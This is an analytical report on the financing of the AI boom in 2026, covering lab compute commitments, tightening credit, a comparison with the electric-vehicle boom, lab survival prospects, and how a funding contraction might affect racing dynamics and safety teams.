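If OpenAI could not pay for the computing that Oracle plans to supply from a new campus in New Mexico, Oracle would still owe rent to the campus's owner, a Blue Owl company. Oracle's shareholders would therefore take the first loss, and the banks that lent to the project would lose money only if Oracle also failed to pay. But Oracle's finances depend partly on OpenAI, so both companies could get into financial trouble at the same time.

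*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft would lose at least $276.2 billion of promised payments if Anthropic stopped paying. Their actual loss would be smaller, because they could use the computing capacity themselves or rent it to someone else. The chip designer Broadcom's exposure is less obvious. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a separate company borrowed about $35 billion to buy Google's chips, which it leases to Anthropic. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of that debt, so its shareholders would bear much of the loss even though Broadcom does not own the chips.

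Nvidia has similarly promised to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until 2032. This promise protects CoreWeave's lenders if one customer leaves, but it would be worth less in a general slump, when Nvidia would have to pay for capacity nobody else wanted while its own chip sales were falling.

Investors can also lose money without any default. When the rating agency S&P lowered its outlook on Meta in October, it also lowered its outlook on the debt of Hyperion and of another Meta data centre, in Texas, although the two projects have different owners. An investor who had bought both to spread risk still depended on Meta's credit for each. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that such arrangements redistribute risk without reducing it, according to Columbia Business School's *Financial risk hiding inside AI boom*.

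### The labs' losses, in cash and on paper

Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026 on revenue of $16.3 billion, yet it took in more cash from its business than it spent. Most of the loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that investors can exchange for shares. If investors lend a company $1 billion through such notes and its share price then triples, the notes become worth about $3 billion, and the company has to report a $2 billion loss even though it has paid out no cash.

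Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in those six months, and it spent $0.5 billion on capital expenditure, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. Its capital spending is low because it rents nearly all its computing, but that will change. The company also plans to equip its own data centres, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

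Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The company blamed extra short-term computing costs and expenses that did not immediately use cash. It still made a profit on its adjusted measure, which leaves out share-based pay. Paying staff in shares uses no cash, but it reduces other shareholders' stake in the company.

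OpenAI's losses are largely cash. It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). The 2026 figure is about 80% higher than an earlier projection, so that projection must have been around $25 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that put OpenAI's quarterly operating loss at $13.5 billion, more than 20 times Anthropic's.

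In July OpenAI projected that it would use up $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, and that its annual revenue would rise from $36 billion to $350 billion over the same period. *甲骨文180亿AI贷款折价滞销，AI融资链压力浮现*, an article by 高 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, relays those figures from the Financial Times. Revenue would have to grow by about 77% a year for four years to meet the target, but it barely grew in October and November 2026. If revenue falls a tenth short of the target in 2030, OpenAI will need up to $35 billion more from investors that year, unless it also cuts costs.

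### What the labs have promised to pay

A draft prospectus in September listed at least $518 billion in commitments by Anthropic with six partners, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* (2026). By 10 November the company reported $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The later total covers more kinds of purchases and leases, so the increase overstates how much Anthropic signed in those two months.

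The timing of the payments matters more than the total:

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The first year's bill is slightly more than Anthropic's current annualized revenue of $68 billion. If revenue doubled by 2028 and then stopped growing, these contracts would take about 86% of it, before staff and other costs.

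Anthropic could avoid some of the payments. About $214 billion of the total either depends on conditions that suppliers have yet to meet, such as finding finance or getting permits, or comes from contracts with termination rights. Anthropic's agreement to rent computing capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month runs until May 2029, but either company can end it with 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Sean says that Anthropic pays the three big cloud companies only as they deliver capacity. A delay would therefore reduce its bill but leave it short of capacity.

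However, the $900.9 billion excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under agreements without a fixed price.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future services. That is little more than 1% of what Anthropic has promised its suppliers. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company plans for demand near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, which means it expects about a 90% chance that demand will be higher. Whether that is cautious depends on how realistic the forecasts are. The American carmakers also left room for error in their plans, but their whole range of expectations was too high.

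OpenAI has told investors to expect even higher computing costs. It projected $600 billion in February and $856 billion in July, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). These are projections, so they may include computing that OpenAI has not yet ordered. They can shrink more easily than Anthropic's total, which consists of contracts.

### How lending tightened

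The loan for Oracle's New Mexico campus was an early sign of trouble. About 20 banks lent roughly $18 billion to the project in late 2025. Banks normally sell much of a loan that size to other investors, which frees them to lend again. By mid-September 2026 they were offering this one at 89 to 91 cents on the dollar and sales had stalled, according to the Financial Times report that 高 relays. Selling the whole loan at 90 cents would have cost the banks $1.8 billion, so they kept more of it than they had planned. In July, S&P had cut Oracle's credit rating to one step above junk, the category for risky borrowers.

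On 24 September news broke that Oracle had sent the developer a force majeure notice, which can let a company delay payments when events outside its control disrupt a contract. The site had struggled to get permits and electricity. The notice did not cancel the lease, and Oracle said the project was on schedule. People close to the loan told The Information that Oracle would owe rent even if the site never got power. Oracle bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar (Peck, 2026, *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*), partly because interest rates had risen, which hurts long-dated bonds most.

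Other borrowers had to offer better terms. Developers had sold four high-yield data-centre bonds since July, all below face value, compared with only three of the previous ten. 董 (2026), in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, relays these figures from The Information, which took them from Morgan Stanley. CleanSpark, a bitcoin miner building a data centre for Meta, sold $2.3 billion of bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar. The discount cost it only about $35 million, but Meta's involvement had previously been enough to reassure buyers. No developer had yet withdrawn a large deal.

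Lending also fell. Companies worldwide issued $113 billion of AI-related debt in June and $23 billion in September, according to Financial Times figures that Mills cites. One very large bond can add tens of billions to a monthly total, so the 80% drop probably exaggerates the change. But several lenders said they were pulling back. Jamie Dimon, who runs JPMorgan, said his bank was tightening credit, and a large European bank told Bloomberg that it was nearing its limit on lending to technology companies.

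By mid-October one of CoreWeave's bonds was yielding more than 15%. Investors were pricing in a more than 60% chance that the company would default, according to a New York Times report that Parekh cites. Such probabilities tend to be too high, because investors also demand extra return for holding a risky bond that they may struggle to sell. Firmus, an AI cloud company, shelved a share offering that would have valued it at more than $30 billion. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion, Ma reports.

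Money was still available to stronger companies. In late October and early November, SpaceX closed $40 billion of debt financing, Microsoft raised $25 billion of debt, Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares, and Oracle said it would raise $20 billion from shares and bonds. SpaceX's deal was larger than all the AI-related debt issued in September. Meta said it wanted to raise money "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". Anthropic's record listing followed two weeks later.

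The reopening was therefore selective, and it may have made borrowing harder for other borrowers. The bond investor Pimco had put about $28 billion into debt for Meta and Oracle data centres, and by late October it had sold about half. Schmedders reports that bond prices later fell because companies were issuing so much new debt. Investors who can lend to Microsoft at a higher interest rate than before have less reason to risk lending to a new developer.

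By early December, funding had contracted for neoclouds and less experienced developers, but not for AI as a whole. The contraction could spread to the rest of AI if lenders also lost confidence in the large companies, whose leases and guarantees support much of the smaller companies' debt. PREA Quarterly (2026), a magazine for property investors, reported in the summer that fears of many data-centre loans falling due at once had eased because developers could sell bonds instead, but in the autumn those bonds became more expensive to sell.

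### Whether customers already cover the cost

Defenders of the boom argue that AI companies are building for customers they already have. Support for this comes from Warren and Gildea's estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. If that is right, revenue could fall by 30% and still cover the cost.

However, the result depends on how long chips last, and Warren and Gildea do not state the lifespan they assumed. The estimate can be tested on the earlier example of a $50 billion data centre, with running costs of $5 billion a year and a required return of 10%, by giving the equipment and buildings separate lifespans. This test assumes that chips and other equipment account for $40 billion of the price, in line with Tully's estimate of about 80%, that the buildings last 20 years, and that the 143% is based on a six-year life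 for the equipment.

| Life of the equipment | Yearly cost | Share covered by revenue | Yearly revenue growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $17.2 billion | 143% | 64% |
| 5 years | $18.5 billion | 133% | 70% |
| 4 years | $20.5 billion | 120% | 79% |
| 3 years | $23.8 billion | 103% | 93% |
| 2 years | $30.5 billion | 80% | 119% |

Revenue covers the cost if the equipment lasts about three years. Leaving out the return to investors moves the break-even point to about three years and four months. So the claim about today's data centres holds under fairly pessimistic assumptions.

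A chip can still work but be worth very little, because newer ones do more computing with the same electricity, so its useful life depends on how scarce computing is. In September, Oracle said customers were renewing contracts for its AI chips at a 20% premium, according to a headline on Wallstreetcn, which suggests that older chips were holding their value. By early December, The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) that data centres could recover their costs quickly at the usage and prices of the time, but warned about short reinvestment cycles and uncertain demand. If demand weakens, revenue will fall and chips will lose their value sooner.

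Some of the revenue may also come from investors rather than customers. OpenAI pays cloud companies partly with money it has raised, and the cloud companies count those payments as revenue. If a tenth of infrastructure revenue came from investors, customers would cover 129% of the cost rather than 143%. If the chips also lasted just four years, customers would cover 108%.

The last column of the table shows the more serious test, which is whether revenue can cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue would have to grow by 64% a year, reaching 2.7 times its present level. Since revenue now exceeds costs by 43%, the estimate implies that yearly costs will almost quadruple. If revenue grew by 40% a year instead, it would cover only 73% of those costs.

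Companies could avoid part of that shortfall by cancelling orders for undelivered chips, which would move much of the loss to Nvidia and other suppliers. Parekh also cites a Bernstein estimate that only about 35% of planned US data-centre capacity is credible. Data centres that are never built will not need customers, but some of their developers will already have borrowed money.

The research firm Gartner estimates that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade and will earn at most $3.6 trillion, or 42% of that. Warren and Gildea's figure of 143% is compatible with this estimate because it covers only the data centres in service today. Gartner's shortfall comes from data centres that companies have yet to finish, and lenders can still refuse to finance many of those.

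### Compared with electric vehicles

The EV and AI booms differ more in how companies paid for them than in the hopes behind them.

| | Electric vehicles | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of cash | Start-ups sold shares; established carmakers used profits from petrol cars | Hyperscalers use profits and bonds; developers and neoclouds borrow; labs sell shares |
| Dependence on subsidy | High in the US, through tax credits and emission rules | Low for public subsidy; high for investors' money at OpenAI |
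| Paying customers | Very few for start-ups; fewer than planned for carmakers | Enough for data centres in service, but perhaps not for those on order |
| Life of the asset | Decades for a factory; several years for a model's tools | Decades for a building; perhaps three to six years for chips |
| Alternative uses | Petrol vehicles, grid batteries | Other companies' AI models and some scientific computing |
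| Spread of debt | Mostly limited to the companies' own lenders | Banks, insurers, pension funds and mutual funds |

AI companies' clearest advantage is that they have customers. But they most closely resemble GM and Ford, which also had customers and built capacity for several times as many. Carmakers' plans failed because growth slowed, and AI companies have made commitments that require much faster growth than the carmakers needed.

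Congress could end the tax credit for electric cars on a fixed date, but investors can withdraw their support for OpenAI at any time, and customers would then face higher prices or tighter usage limits. OpenAI's July forecast put its 2026 revenue at $36 billion, so with a cash loss of $45 billion it would spend about $2.25 for every dollar it earns. Much of the extra spending goes into developing future models, so it is not a per-customer subsidy like the $7,500 credit.

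Chips are easier to reuse than car factories as long as someone wants AI computing. A new tenant can run its own models on a failed company's chips, whereas Ford needs years to turn an electric truck plant into a petrol truck plant. But a carmaker can leave a factory idle while it waits, whereas $40 billion of AI equipment with a five-year life loses about $22 million of value a day, whether or not anyone is using it. If many owners lost their tenants at once, they would all have to cut prices to find new ones.

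Debt matters most to people outside the industry, because savers who never bought an AI share could lose money if the labs' growth disappoints. That was rarely true of people who avoided electric car shares. Northvolt's $5.8 billion of debt was unusually large for a failed EV company, and most of the big carmakers could absorb their own losses. The Hyperion venture alone owes more than four times as much as Northvolt did. A Canadian pension manager has lent to CoreWeave, and one Fidelity mutual fund held about $40 million of CoreWeave's bonds in August 2026, more than 1.6% of the fund's portfolio. The European Central Bank warned in November that AI debt was tying parts of the financial system together.

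## Which AI companies would survive a loss of funding

Dozens of electric carmakers, most of them in China, had run out of money by December 2026, but no frontier AI lab had. *原来，新能源汽车已经替AI死过一遍了* (安申国, 2026), a commentary that compares the two booms, cites a consultancy's count of 23 Chinese electric carmakers that had gone bankrupt, entered liquidation or stopped work by May 2026. Together, those companies had sold about 850,000 cars.

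### What happened to carmakers that ran out of money

Neta sold 152,000 cars in 2022, more than any other Chinese electric start-up. In March 2026 a court gave up on restructuring the company and declared it bankrupt. Creditors claimed 26.6 billion yuan, almost $4 billion, and Neta had about $2 million in cash. Its network provider had cut off the cars' internet connection over unpaid bills, so owners' apps stopped working. Neta's factory equipment had little value to anyone else. The first auction of equipment from its Nanning factory failed, and a second, at a 20% lower price, had attracted no bidders by August. WM Motor, another Chinese start-up, owed a similar amount, and its founder went abroad.

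Rivian survived because Volkswagen wanted its software and electronics. Volkswagen's own car software was years late, and the company agreed to provide up to $5.8 billion, partly in return for the use of Rivian's technology. Rivian's losses were also shrinking. According to Research Affiliates, its production costs exceeded its revenue by $8.45 for every dollar of sales in 2021 and by $0.46 in 2023.

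Lucid depends on money from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, its majority owner. The fund wants to build a car industry in Saudi Arabia as well as make a profit, and Lucid has opened a plant there. An owner with such aims can keep funding a company long after an ordinary investor would stop, though the owner's priorities may change.

BYD needed no rescue because it makes its own batteries and sells enough cars to keep its factories busy. 安申国 puts capacity use at 75% to 90% for BYD and Tesla, under 50% for mid-ranking Chinese carmakers and under 30% for the weakest. If a factory that can build 200,000 cars a year costs 2 billion yuan a year to own and staff, that comes to about 11,800 yuan a car at 85% of capacity and 33,300 yuan at 30%. The weaker company would therefore spend about 21,500 yuan ($3,000) more per car on these costs.

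### Why the Chinese price war lasted

Chinese local governments kept many companies open that should have closed quickly with a handicap like that. To attract Neta, the city of Yichun promised a project worth 5 billion yuan, mostly at public expense. It offered to build the factory, charge no rent for ten years and pay 20,000 yuan for each car sold. The payment per car alone would cancel nearly all of the handicap in the example. A carmaker that loses 15,000 yuan on each car makes 5,000 yuan with the subsidy, so it keeps producing, and healthier rivals have to match its prices.

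The cities of Yichun, Tongxiang and Nanning spent more than 8 billion yuan backing the electric carmaker Neta. Each had reasons to continue even when the company was plainly failing, since its closure would mean losing jobs, taxes and orders for local suppliers. Stephen Dyer of the consultancy AlixPartners therefore expected consolidation to go more slowly in China than elsewhere, according to Business Recorder's *Only 15 electric vehicle brands in China will be financially viable*.

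In July 2025, 129 brands were selling electric cars and plug-in hybrids in China, though the number of companies was smaller because some own several brands. The research firm JATO Dynamics found that 93 of the brands each had less than 0.1% of the market, according to Driving Vision News' *Only 15 EV Brands in China Will Survive to ’30* (2025). Chinese car plants were running at 50% of capacity on average, and BYD and Li Auto were the only listed electric carmakers that had ever made a full-year profit, according to The Standard's *Only 15 electric vehicle brands in China will survive by 2030*. 安申国 puts capacity use at 70.8% in the second quarter of 2026. This figure is probably higher because it covers the whole motor industry, including parts makers.

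The price war took time to reduce profits. TopAuto reports that car prices in China fell by 13.4% in about a year, yet carmakers' average margin rose from 6.3% in 2022 to 7.8% in 2023 because they put pressure on their suppliers and released new models faster. By 2026 the margin had fallen to 3.4%, according to 安申国, although the two sources may define it differently. Regulators told carmakers to stop cutting prices, but Dyer expected the discounts to continue in less visible forms, such as subsidised insurance and interest-free loans.

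AlixPartners predicted that 15 of the 129 brands would be financially viable by 2030, with about 75% of the market and average sales of 1.02 million cars a year each. The other 114 would share about 5 million sales. If they all stayed open, they would average 45,000 cars a year, far below the 400,000 that An Shenguo (安申国) estimates a brand needs to break even. The rating agency S&P expects five to eight brands to make steady profits by 2030, but only 30% to 40% of brands to leave the market. That would leave 70 to 85 brands selling cars without a dependable profit.

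### The first AI failures and rescues

Character.AI, whose app lets people chat with invented characters, is the best-known AI company to have gone bankrupt so far. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In August 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hire its founders. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). In the auction that followed, a company called Smirks and Pangs bid just over $32 million for the brand, apps and models. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). If the court approves both sales, they will bring in about 2% of what Google paid two years earlier.

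A large company can pay a start-up for a licence to its technology and hire its founders and leading researchers without buying the company, which may let it avoid a merger review. Investors get much of the money. The start-up keeps its name and users but must still cover its own expenses. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection in 2024, and Amazon made one with Adept. Both start-ups had been building their own large models, and both stopped trying to compete with the most advanced ones.

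Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls these deals a disaster and notes that Disney also hired Character.AI's chief executive and many of his technical staff only weeks before the bankruptcy. The company also faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users, and it blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that its court filings describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. That title goes too far, because the failure of a consumer app that had lost its founders is weak evidence about Anthropic, whose operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026.

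Volkswagen's payment to Rivian left the carmaker in working order, whereas Google's deal with Character.AI left the start-up much weaker. Much of a carmaker's value lies in its factories, designs and safety approvals, while much of an AI start-up's lies in a few dozen researchers, who can resign. A frontier lab that ran short of money could therefore lose its best people to richer rivals well before it missed a payment, leaving less for a late rescuer to save.

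In February 2026, Elon Musk's SpaceX bought xAI, his AI lab behind the Grok chatbot, in the year's largest merger. The deal valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026). xAI had just raised $20 billion, including $2 billion from Tesla, so this was not a distress sale. But the merger gave xAI access to SpaceX's profits and, from June, to the stock market. Musk had done something similar in 2025, when xAI bought his social network, X, for $33 billion in shares. SpaceX is now evaluating a combination with Tesla, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026). That would put Tesla, the one expensive electric car specialist that rewarded its early investors, in the same company as a frontier lab.

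SpaceX has also bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool. OpenAI decided to stop supplying its models to Cursor but then reversed the decision, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). OpenAI's revenue was flat, so it presumably preferred to keep Cursor as a customer even though a rival owned it.

### What each lab could fall back on

All these rescuers had money to spend. Volkswagen had profits from petrol cars, and SpaceX was four months away from raising $75 billion. In a general funding contraction, potential rescuers would be short of money at the same time as the labs, and we cannot tell from these cases whether they would still pay. The sums in these cases were also much smaller. OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in 2026 alone, nearly eight times what Volkswagen promised Rivian in total.

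| Lab | What it could fall back on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Advertising and cloud profits; chips of its own design | Alphabet's capital spending already exceeds the cash from its operations |
| Meta | Advertising profits | The same, and shareholders may demand cuts |
| xAI | A listed parent with satellite profits and $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September | AI spending far above those profits |
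| Anthropic | About $210 billion in cash; listed shares | Large computing contracts that run for years |
| OpenAI | Reportedly more than $100 billion in cash; suppliers that need it to survive | Heavy losses, no parent and no listed shares |
| DeepSeek | A hedge fund that shares its founder; possibly the Chinese state | Limited access to advanced chips |

Google is in the safest position and looks the most like BYD. It designs its own AI chips, much as BYD makes its own batteries, so it could survive a price war longer than a lab that pays a supplier's profit margin on every chip. Its parent company, Alphabet, could also stop building data centres and still have ample income to pay its researchers.

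xAI's parent is less of a cushion than it seems. SpaceX's satellite internet business made an operating profit of $2.37 billion in the third quarter of 2026, by the figures in Gerut (2026), *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Its AI division spent $16.4 billion on capital projects in the same three months, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). Satellite profits would cover about a seventh of that, so lenders and shareholders have to supply much of the rest. Analysts expect SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, up from about $51 billion in 2025.

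The division's revenue of $7.56 billion also depends on rival labs, because SpaceX leases computing to Anthropic and Google. If Anthropic paid its full rent of $1.25 billion a month throughout the quarter, it supplied about half of that revenue. Because Anthropic can leave at short notice, xAI has less protection from long contracts than its revenue suggests. Anthropic itself has few long contracts with its customers.

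Anthropic held $131 billion in cash before its share offering, according to Mowshowitz, and the offering raised another $81.3 billion. Even with no revenue, that would cover its computing contracts for just over two years, not counting staff and other costs. It can also sell more shares, but in a slump it would have to issue more of them to raise the same amount. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, it can raise $50 billion by issuing about 3% more shares. If its value fell by 80%, it would have to issue about 17% more.

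OpenAI is the most exposed of the large labs. 新浪财经's *OpenAI烧钱远超预期，1.25万亿估值的上市计划会推迟吗？* (2026), an AI-written article and so a weak source, puts OpenAI's cash at more than $100 billion at the end of September. That cash and the $11 billion OpenAI had secured by early November could cover its expected losses until about the end of 2028. But those losses assume fast growth, and the article gives a 2027 revenue forecast of $105 billion. If revenue instead stayed at its present rate of about $50 billion a year and costs did not fall, the money would run out around the end of 2027. In practice, OpenAI would need less computing because it would have fewer customers than forecast, so the money would last somewhat longer.

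OpenAI may well grow slowly, because customers switch models easily. According to 虎嗅网, GPT-6.2, released in November, took 5.9% of spending on models that developers use in their own software, compared with 23.9% for GPT-6 at the same stage. Investors have other reasons for caution. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI told them its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had indicated a month earlier. Investors can also now buy Anthropic's shares instead, and one who backs both companies told the Financial Times that Anthropic's listing had hurt OpenAI more than anyone else.

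OpenAI plans to list its shares in the first half of 2027, when it should still have plenty of cash. If the listing failed, several companies would have reason to step in as Volkswagen did. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after a restructuring in 2025, and Oracle and Nvidia have based much of their plans on its orders. In the summer, Nvidia was discussing guarantees for up to $250 billion of OpenAI's financing, according to 安申国. A sovereign fund could help, as with Lucid, but could hardly do so alone, since OpenAI's projected cash needs to 2030 are close to a third of the Saudi fund's total assets.

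Smaller independent labs with little revenue are more fragile than OpenAI. They are also cheap enough that a hyperscaler could license their technology and hire their staff, so these labs are more likely to disappear that way than through bankruptcy.

### Whether China would gain

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that an American bust could help Chinese developers. American companies would run short of money, raise prices, lay off staff and turn to defence contracts. They would leave much of the world, especially poorer countries, to cheaper Chinese models. Once a country had built those models into its infrastructure, switching would be expensive. Chinese developers could survive because they get some of their money from the state and favour small, open models that are cheap to run.

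Chatham House thought that language models were reaching a plateau, but they continued to improve rapidly in 2026. Its prediction about prices is also doubtful. Half-empty data centres would make American models cheap to run, at least until the chips wore out, much as spare cables made bandwidth cheap after the fibre-optic bust. OpenAI might have to raise its prices, since investors now cover more than half of its spending, but Google could then take its customers.

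Defence contracts would not fill the gap either. The Pentagon contracts that Chatham House mentions, awarded to four American labs in 2025, were worth up to $200 million each, and OpenAI uses up that much cash in less than two days.

Chinese labs also have less money than talk of state support suggests. China plans 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in its computing network over five years, according to 安申国. That is about $110 billion a year, half of what Amazon alone plans to spend in 2026. The Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and raised little more than $1 billion between them, compared with Anthropic's $81.3 billion. Chinese technology shares also tend to move with American ones, so a crash in New York would make it harder for Chinese labs to sell shares. Cities that lost money on Neta may be slower to back an AI company.

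Chips are a tighter limit than money. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips and had never been money. The comparison with electric cars, which Chatham House uses as a precedent, is weakest on this point. Chinese carmakers had the world's cheapest batteries at home, and their Western rivals had to catch up. In AI, American companies design the best chips and the US government decides who may buy them.

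A bust could loosen or tighten that limit. Nvidia would have unsold chips and a strong reason to lobby for sales to China, and President Trump already said in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy its H200 chip. But Chatham House expects that the United States might respond to a bust with new export controls, though it notes that smugglers get around such controls and that the controls push China to develop its own chips.

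Chinese developers would therefore be more likely to gain users in price-sensitive markets than to build the most capable models. They might not earn much from those users. Chinese carmakers won most of the world's electric car sales, but the price war thinned their margins and bankrupted some of them.

### Racing, oversight and concentrated power

Fewer labs might mean less pressure to release models before they are safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between AI teams that only the first to finish wins. Each team chooses how much care to take, which lowers the chance of a disaster but slows the team down. Adding teams can lead all of them to take less care, especially if willingness to take risks matters more than skill.

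However, it matters which labs disappear. When every team in the model knows how capable the others are, the leader's level of care depends on its lead over the runner-up, so losing the fifth-place team doesn't affect it. A contraction would probably remove small labs first. Even if OpenAI failed as well, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would still be racing, and some of them would have hired its researchers. Similarly, weak carmakers helped start China's price war, but strong ones could afford to continue it. Dyer said in 2024 that as long as big companies such as BYD still had a gross margin, "there's always room for a further price war".

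An AI company may be more dangerous in the months before it fails than afterward. A lab with two years of cash has a lot to lose by releasing a faulty model, but one with three months left may go bankrupt anyway, and a risky release could be its best chance of attracting new money.

Agreements to slow AI development should be easier to reach among fewer companies. Ten labs form 45 pairs that have to trust each other, while four form six. That could matter for Anthropic. By Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow its development unless the whole industry does. An agreement among American labs would still leave out Chinese labs, which may also survive.

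Competition also provides checks that a smaller industry would lose. Customers who distrust one lab can move to another, as can employees who object to their company's conduct. Rival labs can also test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Internal checks are a poor substitute. Anthropic's trust, for example, is meant to protect the public interest, but Mowshowitz notes that the company's founders and employees together can overrule it.

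Mergers can also reduce what outsiders know. xAI's results now appear as one division in SpaceX's accounts, and SpaceX does not disclose in the filing which industries the division's customers come from, according to EconoTimes. A stock market listing can reveal more. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's contracts comes from its prospectus. But financial disclosure rules exist to protect investors, and a company can satisfy them without revealing much about how it tests its models.

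A regulator inspecting four labs could know each one better than if it had to inspect twenty, but it might also find them harder to punish. Yichun's local government was also Neta's landlord and gave it subsidies, so it could not be strict with the company without risking its own investment. A national government that relied on two or three labs for defence work and economic growth would face the same conflict if one of them broke the rules.

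## What a contraction would do to safety teams and safety funding

Most people who study how advanced AI can go wrong work either for the labs or for organisations that depend on grants. Charities, universities and government institutes do related work outside the labs, and a few very rich donors supply much of the money. A funding contraction would affect lab employees and grant-funded researchers differently.

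### What the companies spend

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The company published the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. It cautioned that the share is a poor measure of total safety effort because safety research usually needs less computing than training a frontier model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

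OpenAI promised much more in July 2023, when it set up a superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It offered the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never received it. The two percentages measure different things, but a promised share clearly means little unless outsiders can check that the team receives it.

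The staffing figures are older. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the long-term safety of very capable AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. This was his own count and excluded staff who deal with everyday misuse.

Closing a safety team would save a struggling lab very little. Suppose a lab has 300 safety staff who cost $1.5 million each a year, including shares. Together they would cost $450 million a year, or 1% of the $45 billion that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. Similarly, if safety work used only 6% of a lab's research computing, ending all of it would not be enough to reduce that computing by 30%.

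The delays caused by safety work can cost a lab much more than the work itself. If a test delays a model by a month, and the model would have brought in an extra $1 billion that month, the lab loses more than twice the safety team's yearly budget. A lab that is running out of money would therefore have a stronger reason to shorten the tests than to lay off the testers.

### Cuts while money was plentiful

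Technology companies have closed or reorganised several such teams since 2023, mostly while they were raising or spending record sums.

| Date | What happened | Reason the company gave | Money at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft closed its ethics and society team | Part of 10,000 job cuts; other staff would continue the work | Cutting costs, but investing billions in OpenAI |
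| May 2024 | OpenAI closed the superalignment team | Other research teams would take over its work | Raised $6.6 billion five months later |
| October 2025 | Meta cut staff who reviewed products for risks | Software could do more of the reviews | Rapidly increasing its AI spending |
| February 2026 | OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team | Reorganisation | Raising more than $100 billion |
| July 2026 | OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive | Safety staff would influence decisions earlier | Preparing to list its shares |
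| July 2026 | OpenAI split up its preparedness team, by one account | Streamlining before the listing | Preparing to list its shares |

Of these companies, only Microsoft was cutting costs across the business. Its ethics and society team, which helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI, had about 30 people in 2020. A reorganisation in October 2022 reduced it to about seven. According to the newsletter Platformer, an executive told staff at the time that Microsoft's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's latest models to customers very quickly. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the rules that the team helped designers follow.

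Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, complained that the company gave computing and other resources to product teams instead, according to *三大巨头接连翻车，大模型的安全防线怎么总绷不住？* (苗, 2026). The Mission Alignment team took over some of the superalignment team's role in September 2024 and lasted 17 months before OpenAI moved its six members to other teams. In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, became the sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years.

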